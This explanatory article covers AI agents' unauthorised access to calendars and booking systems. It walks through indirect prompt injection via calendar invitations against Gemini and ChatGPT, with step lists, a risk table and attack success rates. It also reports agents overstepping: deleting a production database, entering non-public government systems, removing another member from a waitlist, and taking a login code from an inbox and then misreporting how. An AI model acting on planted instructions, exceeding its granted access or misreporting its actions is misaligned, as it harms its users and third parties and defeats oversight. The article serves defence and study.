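# Unauthorised access by AI agents to calendars and booking systems: detection and prevention

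## Calendars, booking accounts and unauthorised access

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software, such as creating an event or submitting a form. Agents now read their users' calendars, move meetings and reserve tables, rooms and appointments, mostly through the users' accounts. Access is unauthorised when someone reads, changes or blocks a calendar or booking against the wishes of the people entitled to decide about it. This can happen because the agent makes a mistake, or because an outsider steers the agent or steals the access the user gave it.

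Consumer products made the problem common during 2026. Meta released an agent named Muse in September, and OpenAI has since released "always on" helpers named dots, according to an Associated Press report carried by the news site KSL in October. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that such an agent tends to enter an office when an employee clicks Allow on a permission screen, letting a new app read mail, see the calendar and open files. He adds that most Microsoft 365 setups do nothing to prevent this.

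### What a calendar holds

A calendar event is a structured record. *JSCalendar* (Jenkins and Stepanek, 2021), a data format from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has fields for an event's title, description, physical and virtual locations (such as a video link), repetition rules, free-or-busy status and privacy setting. Meetings also have a guest list. Many calendar systems can show colleagues only the free and busy times, which is enough to find a free slot.

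A few months of these records reveal a good deal about a person. In *Roman Danyliw's No Objection on draft-ietf-calext-jscalendar-30*, a pre-publication review of the format, Danyliw asked for a stronger warning that calendar data can reveal a user's social network and location. Another IETF review thread, *Benjamin Kaduk's Discuss on draft-ietf-calext-eventpub-extensions-13*, raises a danger peculiar to calendars, which is that an attacker can see where someone will be and plan around it. Much of the data also belongs to other people. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading a user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it. An agent that reads calendar invitations raises the same problem.

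A person who controls a calendar can change other people's schedules. *iTIP* (Daboo, 2009), the IETF's scheduling standard, gives examples in which an organiser cancels a group event, removes attendees, changes one instance of a recurring meeting or requests someone's busy times. According to guidance on calendar abuse from the industry consortium CalConnect, these messages pass between different companies' calendar systems, most commonly by email. An intruder in one account can therefore cancel a meeting for a dozen people or send them all a false meeting link.

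Outsiders already try to get the same effects by forgery. CalConnect's *iMIP and Security* lists unsolicited invitations that are automatically added to a victim's calendar, forged organisers, phishing addresses in the location or description field, and floods of messages. *Mitigation of iTIP threats* adds the unauthorised replacement of a meeting's organiser. Someone who acts through an agent with access to the organiser's account doesn't need to forge anything, because the messages come from that account.

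Booking systems hold similar records, but a business runs them, and each reservation takes a slot that another customer might have wanted. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses airline reservations as its opening example, in the part titled *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. In this example, a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. Boarding staff may also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline might want to keep that list from the clerk, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

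### Three routes into the software

The tidiest route is a connector, the link through which an agent reads or changes data in another application. Connectors commonly rely on OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act in another without handing over a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, sets out what was wrong with sharing passwords: the outside application had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the user could not cut off one application without cutting off all of them. Under OAuth the exchange usually runs like this:

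1. The agent's application sends the user to the calendar provider's login page, together with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in there, out of the application's sight, and approves or refuses.
3. The provider sends back a code that expires within minutes, and the application exchanges it for an access token, a digital key showing that the user has granted access.
4. The application presents the token with each request, and the calendar server checks it before answering.

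Each token has a scope, a named set of permitted operations, such as reading only free and busy times. The provider defines the scopes and may grant less than the application requested. Access tokens expire, after an hour in Hardt's sample exchange, but the provider can also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. This gives the application standing access, which remains valid between the user's requests. A scope is defined by kinds of operation, with little restriction on their purpose, so a token that permits editing events will generally also permit editing the wrong one.

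Users can lose track of what they have connected to their agents. Heaton retells the case of Shane Mac, a software executive who linked his company's Slack, a workplace chat service, to one of his personal agents. All his agents turned out to share the same connections, and one of them posted his private bank balance in a company channel. The story rests on Mac's own account in Business Insider.

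The second route is a browser where the user is already logged in. The agent opens the calendar or the restaurant's booking page and clicks through it, and the website treats each click as the user's. This works even if the site offers no connector, but the login session is not limited to a scope the user chose for the agent. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on one item in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs that item's page and comment box, and should have no access to the rest of the user's session. This limit is hard to enforce because the agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about keystrokes cannot easily distinguish a comment from a deletion.

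An agent can also control the user's device, reading the screen, files or notifications as the operating system's permissions allow and operating the calendar app much as a person would. The extent of this access can be hard to determine, even afterwards. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, although he had not granted it that access. Meta's spokesman replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in" and requires the user to enable two separate settings. Aten said he had enabled neither. The KSL page reports both accounts but does not establish which is correct. On October 2, Apple announced new Mac controls, citing agents that access mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, but it did not name any product.

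An agent's route into an account also affects what investigators can later find in the audit log, which records who did what, when and through which application. Requests through a connector can carry the application's own identifier, but an agent's clicks in a logged-in browser may look exactly like the user's.

### Dana's meeting, and four ways it can go wrong

Dana, a hypothetical employee, asks her agent on Monday to find a free hour with her colleague Owen on Thursday and book it. She has connected the agent to her work calendar with a token that lets it read and edit her own events and see when colleagues are busy. If all goes well, the agent checks Dana's events for Thursday, requests Owen's busy times, finds that both are free from two to three and creates the event. The calendar server then sends Owen an invitation.

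Whether any other action would be unauthorised depends on more than the token. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it unauthorised to release information, modify it or deny its use against the wishes of whoever controls it. They added that doing so may also break the limits the system is meant to enforce. Their definition puts the person's wishes before the technical barrier. They also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. For agents, "unauthorised" covers four different situations.

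Sometimes an agent gets access that nobody granted. Dana's token covers Owen's busy times and nothing else about him. Suppose the agent requests one of Owen's events by its number, and a server fault returns the whole record, revealing that Owen has a hospital appointment. Neither Owen nor the company had given Dana access to that record. Aten's complaint about Muse, if he is right, describes this kind of access.

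In other cases the user granted the access, but the action lies outside the request. For example, Dana and Owen have no common free hour, so the agent cancels Dana's weekly call with a supplier to make one. The token permits the cancellation, but Dana never asked for it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to do so. They tested four AI models on 286 tasks in simulated workplaces and other settings, and the agents acted outside the user's authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. This figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks from cases in which agents had overstepped, or from variations on them, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible.

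It can be hard to tell what a user has authorised an agent to do. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, the agent agreed a pickup, gave the buyer his home address and said he was there. Robb told the Associated Press that Meta had attributed the disclosure to an "always allow" permission he had granted at the start. He had assumed that the agent would check with him first. Meta's explanation implies that he had authorised the disclosure, though he had not meant to.

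A third party may instead steer the agent. For example, an outsider sends Dana an invitation for Thursday whose description contains text meant for the agent. While looking for a free hour, the agent reads the text, treats it as an instruction and copies Dana's week of meetings into an event that the outsider can open. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The firm Miggo Security demonstrated a version of it against Google's assistant Gemini, according to Mint's *Researchers find Google Gemini can be used to steal your private data*. The researchers say Google confirmed and mitigated the flaw.

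A thief can gain access to a calendar without the agent doing anything. For example, a thief copies Dana's refresh token from the agent company's servers, uses it to obtain a new access token and downloads her calendar overnight. Hardt anticipated thefts like this. Hardt's OAuth standard ties each refresh token to the application that received it, so the company can change that application's credentials to stop the thief from using stolen tokens. This is faster than revoking the tokens one by one.

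The server breaks its own rules when it exposes Owen's appointment, but not when it accepts the supplier cancellation, the copied meetings or the thief's download, because each of those requests arrives with a valid token and falls within the token's scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the action is allowed. An agent can pass authentication with a genuine token and still lack the authority to do what it is doing.

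Dana's permission is also separate from the booking platform's. Suppose she asks the agent for a meeting room, and it reserves one at a shared office through her logged-in browser. The office's operator may forbid automated bookings, even though Dana asked for this one. The operator may also welcome agents when Dana doesn't want a room. Whose permission counts in law is under dispute. The 1975 definition refers to the person who controls the information, but at least two parties control the information in a reservation.

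### The confused deputy

The invitation that steers Dana's agent causes a kind of failure that predates AI. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example in what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory. The staff had to give the compiler permission to write files in that directory, which also contained the company's billing file.

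Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler's licence was valid and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy does not report whether the user meant any harm.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and someone would have to modify the compiler whenever the staff added another. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy thought the fault was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and could not specify which one it was using. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that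 some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, a design in which a single object both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user could then give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but not for the billing file, because he had no capability for it.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that someone without access induces to use it on their behalf. For example, an outsider who cannot read Dana's calendar gets her agent to read it for them. The agent that cancels the supplier call makes a different mistake, because it misuses Dana's authority while carrying out her own task, with no outsider involved. Surapani and colleagues attribute the return of the confused deputy problem to a separation of roles, in which the user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the token and the service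 that receives the request may all be distinct.

Agents are in one respect worse placed than the compiler, whose programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output. A language model receives both Dana's request and the outsider's description as text. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds, because it has to follow some of them, such as a tool's documentation, to do its work. They argue that a useful adjustment differs from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

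### Least privilege

The standard way to limit misuse of authority is to grant less of it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among their eight design principles, saying that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A slightly narrower version that Saltzer published in 1974, quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, applied to programs and to "every privileged user". Saltzer and Schroeder justify the rule mainly because it limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to examine when they suspect misuse.

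Dana's token falls far short of this standard. Her request only requires the agent to see when two people are busy on one day and create one event. The token lets it read and edit everything in her calendar, and the refresh token extends that access long after Thursday. With a narrower grant, the agent could not have cancelled the supplier call or copied meeting titles for the outsider, and anyone who stole the token would have gained little. Owen's hospital appointment would still have leaked, because that fault was in the server.

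Matching permissions to the task is harder for an agent than for an ordinary app. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, a phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs at installation. The permissions an agent needs become known only when the user states a task, and they can change with the next request. If Dana writes "clear my Friday" on Tuesday, the agent now needs permission to cancel meetings. Some part of the system has to infer that permission from three words, possibly after the agent has read the outsider's invitation.

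## Hidden instructions in calendar invitations

Anyone who knows Dana's email address can send her a calendar invitation and choose its title, description and location. Depending on her settings, the event may appear in her calendar before she replies. Dana can ignore an odd invitation, but her agent reads it whenever it checks that day's events.

An indirect prompt injection by this route usually takes five steps:

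1. The outsider writes instructions for the agent into an event's title or description and invites the victim.
2. The calendar adds the event. Nothing more happens until the victim asks the agent about her day.
3. The agent requests the day's events, and the calendar server returns the outsider's text along with the real meetings.
4. The model reads everything together. If it mistakes the outsider's text for its user's wishes, it acts on it with the user's access.
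5. The agent answers the original question, so the victim may notice nothing.

An ordinary calendar program only displays an invitation's description, but a language model reads it alongside the user's request and has to infer from wording and position which parts to follow. Developers can mark where outside data begins and ends, and train models to ignore commands inside it. Models then follow such commands less often, but an outsider can still imitate the marks or phrase an instruction to look like part of the user's task.

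The attack also fails if the agent does not retrieve the poisoned event. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an analysis of how such attacks unfold, notes that retrieval is not guaranteed. If Dana asks only about Thursday, an invitation for the following week may never reach the model.

### Fourteen scenarios against Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They assumed an attacker with a laptop, the victim's email address and no special knowledge of AI. In most tests, they sent an invitation with instructions in its title, then asked the assistant a routine question about upcoming events. They used only their own accounts and devices.

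One invitation made Gemini delete another event from the calendar. Others made it open an apartment's windows, switch on a boiler, or start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. A pair of invitations made it send the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

Google had built some protection against this into Gemini. A coordinating model handed tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, the home and the phone. Only the coordinator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working context private. But the calendar agent had to return its results to the coordinator, and these included the poisoned title. The title contained an instruction for the coordinator to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks". The coordinator then started the home or phone agent itself, which it was allowed to do.

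The authors sorted 14 scenarios into five threat classes by what the injected text can do. It can affect only the current conversation, enter the assistant's long-term memory and affect later conversations, make the agent that read it misuse its tools, start a different agent, or open another app on the phone. The authors combined likelihood and impact scores for each scenario, first without countermeasures and then with the ones they proposed.

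| Scenario | Threat class | Risk before | Estimated risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive replies | Current conversation | High | Low |
| Spam | Current conversation | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing | Current conversation | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation | Long-term memory | Low | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Tool misuse | Medium | Very low |
| Opening windows | Starting another agent | Critical | Medium |
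| Switching on a boiler | Starting another agent | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Starting another agent | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | Opening another app | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | Opening another app | High | Low |
| Streaming video of the user | Opening another app | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meetings | Opening another app | Very high | Medium |
| Leaking emails | Opening another app | Critical | Medium |
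| A self-spreading worm | Opening another app | Critical | Medium |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the risks rate high or above, although their own ratings give ten of 14, or 71%. They ran 11 of the scenarios. They based their case for the phishing and worm risks on extensions of attacks they had run, and their case for disinformation on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They rated deleted events medium because they assumed that a user can easily put a meeting back. That assumption is weaker for a hospital appointment than for a lunch, because the user might miss the appointment before noticing the deletion.

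The authors estimated the ratings in the last column without retesting Gemini. They left the impact scores unchanged and lowered the likelihood from "very likely" to "unlikely", reasoning that an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from zero to three. The new average is 1.17, and "moderately likely" begins at 1.2. If preparation took a few weeks instead of months, the average would rise to 1.33 and all six medium risks would return to high.

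The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then extended its requirement for user approval to more sensitive operations, tightened its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google reported that it had rerun the original attacks with many variations in internal tests and that the defences held. It also called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded videos of them on its live products.

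### Private meetings copied into a new event

Miggo Security's attack on Gemini, published in January 2026, got past the defences Google had added. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes the attack. The researchers put ordinary-looking instructions in the description of an invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the schedule, it summarised the user's private meetings, created a new event and put the summary in its description. Gemini then gave the user a harmless answer, such as that the time was free, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026).

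The leak depended on who could see the new event. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) quotes Miggo as saying the attacker could see it in "many enterprise calendar configurations". TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* instead reports that Gemini adds the attacker to the event. Stricter sharing settings would hide the event from the attacker in Miggo's version, but might do nothing if the attacker were a guest.

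The instructions were hard to detect because summarising meetings and creating an event are routine tasks for a calendar agent, and the attack needed no suspicious link or outside server. According to Android Authority, Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the 2025 research. Google has since added protections against this type of attack.

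Miggo's attack consisted entirely of plain language, which gives some reason to doubt that an attacker needs a cluster of processors to get past a deployed defence. The result does not directly test the lower ratings in the table, because the defences Google deployed differ from those Nassi and colleagues scored.

### From a calendar to an email account

ChatGPT became vulnerable to a similar attack when it gained access to users' calendars. In August 2025 OpenAI let some subscribers connect it to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, an opt-in feature described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT is inside your Gmail inbox and reviewing your calendar*. The following month Eito Miyamura, a software entrepreneur, posted a video on X of an attack that used instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. The user did not have to accept the invitation. When they asked ChatGPT to look at their calendar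 and help them prepare for the day, it read the instructions, searched their email and sent private information to the attacker.

In this case, instructions that arrived through the calendar led the agent to leak data from the inbox, so the damage depended on everything the user had connected to the agent. Miyamura acknowledged that ChatGPT asked the user for approval in the developer mode he used, but argued that people would tire of these requests and click through them. His evidence is a recorded demonstration, which shows that the attack could work but not how often.

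Google said publicly that month that the threat "is not specific to Google", according to Gülen (2025) in *Gmail hit by AI prompt injection attack via calendar*. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Neither statement provides a fix for the attack Miyamura showed.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

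All three demonstrations were tests by researchers, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using a calendar invitation to steer someone's agent. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent can still answer the user's question normally after a successful attack, so the user may not notice it.

Google looked for planted instructions on the web by searching a public archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. It searched for known injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent behind them, and had people review the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to guide AI systems or keep them away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category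 grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive excludes most social media, and a search of public pages cannot cover private calendars.

Criminals already send malicious calendar invitations in large numbers, aimed at people rather than agents. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports that the security company Check Point detected a few thousand such emails in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Another company, Sublime Security, recorded a thirteenfold rise from July to August. Both companies sell email security, and their counts cover only what they detect. Many of the invitations lead to fake Microsoft login pages. The senders can already reach calendars, and adding a paragraph of instructions for an agent would take them almost no effort.

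### Keeping the text away from the agent

Google Calendar lets users choose whether it adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the invitation email. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) recommends the last option, which is in the web version's event settings. It is somewhat less convenient, but it stops strangers from silently placing text in the calendar.

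The known-senders option is weaker because, as Nassi and colleagues point out, a person who wants to track someone may be a spouse, a boss or a former friend who is already a known sender. They also mention Google's warning that this option can reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which may put people off choosing it.

Neither option blocks instructions that arrive by email. An invitation normally arrives as an email too, so an agent that reads both may find the same text there. Nassi and colleagues repeated their video attack with an email instead of an invitation. A company's email filter may also quarantine the message but leave the event in the calendar, as Zorz explains, so security teams should check that removing a malicious email also removes its event.

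A content filter examines text before the model reads it and can withhold whatever looks like an attack. It can miss attacks like the one Miggo found, in which each instruction was plausible on its own. It can also flag harmless text. When Google searched the web for injection phrases, most of the initial hits were harmless, many of them articles about prompt injection. Calendar descriptions often contain legitimate instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday or to copy a deadline into the team calendar. A filter strict enough to stop Miggo's text would probably remove some of these as well. Miggo's researchers therefore also called for defences that track where data came from.

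Nassi and colleagues propose running the same request twice, once with the outside data and once without, and asking the user to confirm if the results differ. If Dana only asks what is on her calendar, neither run should create an event. The comparison would be less useful if she said "deal with my new invitations", because the right action would depend on what the invitations contain.

Google's added confirmations take effect after the model has accepted the false instruction. Google now requires explicit approval for potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, which appears to include deleting a calendar event. This works well against the deletion attack, because a user who asked only for a list of meetings has an obvious reason to refuse a request to delete one. Miggo's attack, however, created an event "without any direct user interaction", as Eliyahu told The Hacker News.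 A confirmation that covered only deletions would not have stopped it, but requiring one for every new event would interrupt one of the most common requests to a calendar agent.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

If the hidden text reaches the agent, the outcome depends partly on the model. Anthropic compared models from several companies in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests. The benchmark, from the security firm Gray Swan, measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the excerpt in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic has an interest in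 the result, although the benchmark belongs to another company.

In OpenAI's own tests, reported in August, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Luna was the most resistant of the three in these tests but the least resistant in Gray Swan's. If OpenAI counted single attempts, that would explain its lower percentages but not the reversed order. The set of attacks evidently affects the result a great deal.

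Two of the three demonstrations targeted Gemini, but the available figure for it is older. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a success rate of 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026, compared with 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. These results are for the models alone, without the filters and confirmations that Google adds in its products.

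Safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. For Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, The Decoder reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, zero in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. OpenAI similarly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

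The browser scenarios concern web pages, and Gray Swan's test covers injection in general. The rate for calendar invitations could be higher or lower than in either.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

An outsider can send more than one invitation. If each of *n* invitations independently has probability *p* of steering the agent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

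In Gray Swan's test, single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a 27% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 96% in a hundred. If *p* were only 0.1%, the chance would be 9.5% in a hundred attempts and 63% in a thousand.

Several developers' tests give both a single-attempt rate and a rate for repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked against them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat provides those for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards.

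| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the measured rate in every row, by a wide margin in most. The likely reason is that attempts against the same model in the same situation tend to fail together, so repeating an attack adds little where the model is nearly immune to it. Suppose a fifth of the test situations have a success rate of 15.5% per attempt and the rest are immune. The average is still 3.1%, but at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in only about 18% of situations, close to the 20.0% measured for Sol.

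The formula probably gives too high an estimate for Opus 5 too. The model's 2.0% attack success rate already covers 15 attempts, and using the formula to extend it to 100 gives about 13%. Safeguards lower these rates, but repeated attempts still raise them. VentureBeat reports that with safeguards on, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 by the 200th attempt in 57.1% of cases.

Attempts are even harder to count with calendars, because an agent may read ten planted invitations in answer to one question, which is closer to a single long attempt than to ten separate ones. The victim may also notice so many invitations. But an attacker can learn from failures and test invitations on their own account with the same product until one works. Nassi and colleagues did all their testing on their own accounts. After enough testing, the attacker might send the victim only one invitation, with a much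 better chance of success than the average attempt in a benchmark.

An attacker with no particular target can also send one invitation each to many people. If 10,000 people have agents that read the invitation, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of following the hidden instructions, the expected number of successes is ten, even if the attempts are not independent. The actual number could be far from ten because many of those people will use the same product and model, so one wording might succeed against hundreds of them and another against none.

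## Agents that exceed their user's request

An agent can act without authorisation even when no outsider has planted anything for it to read. Dana's agent did this when it cancelled her supplier call to free an hour. Agents overstep when they treat an obstacle as something to get round, use access the user granted for another purpose, or act on an instruction they have misread or made up. A single incident can involve more than one of these.

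### Getting round an obstacle

An agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. An error message is also a result, so if a booking site returns "login required" or "no free slots", the model may stop and tell the user, or it may look for another way to finish the task.

Agents are useful largely because they persist, since one that gave up whenever a page failed to load would rarely book anything. But a technical fault and a refusal can look alike. If Dana's agent can't see Owen's calendar for Thursday, the server may be down or Owen may have chosen not to share it, and the agent may get the same short error in both cases.

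OpenAI disclosed an example in September 2026, according to Mint. One of its internal models was researching public statistics, had trouble finding them, and entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI said the model had taken actions it was not permitted to take. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, though this finding comes from OpenAI's own investigation.

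A more destructive case involved PocketOS, whose software car-rental companies use to run everything from reservations to payments. Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* retells an account that PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X in April. Crane had given a routine task to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent encountered mismatched credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, which permitted far more than PocketOS had realised. The deletion destroyed the live database and its volume-level backups.

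When asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging system, a separate copy for testing. The obstacle led the agent to look for a fix, the token's excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the wrong guess made it seriously harmful. This account relies on Crane's post, and the model generated its explanation after the event, so the explanation may not describe what led to the deletion.

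Other customers can also stand in the way of a user's request. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) mentions an Australian gym member whose agent removed someone else from a class waiting list to get its user a place.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute sometimes went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how a consumer's calendar agent would behave, but they suggest that agents can overstep without being stuck.

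### Login codes in a connected inbox

Instinct is an invite-only personal assistant from Spear Street Technology. It can connect to a user's email, messages and calendar to make reservations, book flights or clear out an inbox. In a September 2026 case reported by Business Insider, a user asked it to cancel two registrations on Luma, a website for organising events. The agent took a one-time login code from the user's connected Gmail account without asking, and then gave a false account of how it had logged in.

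The same method would work on many other websites. Suppose Dana has connected her inbox so that her agent can find invitations, and asks it to move a dental appointment:

1. The agent opens the dentist's booking page and enters Dana's email address.
2. The website emails a six-digit code to that address.
3. The agent reads the code through the email connector and types it in.
4. The website accepts the code as proof that Dana is there, and opens her whole account.

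A code sent by email proves only that whoever enters it can read the inbox. This was reasonable evidence of identity when only the account holder normally read that inbox. A password often adds less protection than it seems to, because many websites will email a link to reset it. Dana may therefore have given the agent a way into her accounts with the dentist, the airline and several restaurants when she connected her inbox, although the permission screen listed only email.

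None of those accounts has a scope that limits the agent. If Dana had connected the dentist's booking system through OAuth, the dentist could have issued a token that only let the agent move appointments. Because the agent logged in with a code instead, it can do whatever Dana can do on the website, which may include reading her treatment history or changing her phone number. The website may send a warning about the new login, but probably to the same inbox. An agent with permission to tidy the inbox could archive the warning before Dana sees it.

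Accounts are harder to enter this way when their login codes or keys don't pass through the inbox. An authenticator app generates codes on the user's phone, and the user's device or password manager stores passkeys, which are cryptographic keys. Codes sent by text message also bypass the inbox, although an agent that can read the phone's notifications might see them.

Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* points out that an agent able to fetch a code from Gmail can also read everything else in the account. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists an August 2026 case in which Instinct, after losing access to a user's Google account, reportedly summarised emails it had retained. If the report is right, disconnecting Gmail would stop the agent from fetching new codes but would leave it with the old messages.

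The login on Luma is a borderline case. The user wanted the registrations cancelled, which may have been impossible without logging in, and might well have agreed to let the agent use the code. A human assistant with access to the same inbox might have done the same, but would be expected to ask the first time, or at least to mention it afterwards.

The agent's false explanation took away the user's chance to object. A user who learns that an agent is using login codes from their inbox can forbid it or disconnect the inbox. It is less clear whether the agent was concealing anything. A model composes its explanation from the text available to it at the time, and if the record of an earlier step is missing or unclear, it may describe a plausible login instead of the real one. The user is misinformed either way, so an agent's own explanation is poor evidence of how it got into an account.

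### Permissions granted at set-up

An agent given access for one purpose can also end up using it for another on the user's own device. In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted actions by the company's agent Muse (carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*). One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she said she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones.

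Reuters tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it bypassed Meta's connector system and took the text from the phone's notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both tests, Muse relied on permissions the user had granted during set-up. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

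IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse did not break Signal's encryption. Encryption protects a message in transit between phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt it to display it. Anything that reads the screen or notifications gets the decrypted text. Calendar reminders and booking confirmations also appear as notifications, so an agent could read those without a calendar connector.

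The tests show that Muse could access the messages, but not that it does so unasked, because the testers told it to. The evidence that it does so unasked comes from the employees' posts. The Mac result also makes Jason Aten's earlier complaint about private messages more plausible, but it doesn't show whether he had enabled the two settings.

Other posts described behaviour that a broad permission would not explain. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it mentioned two bank balances, at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him somebody else's details. Colleagues reported messages about childcare requests they had not made and products they had not ordered.

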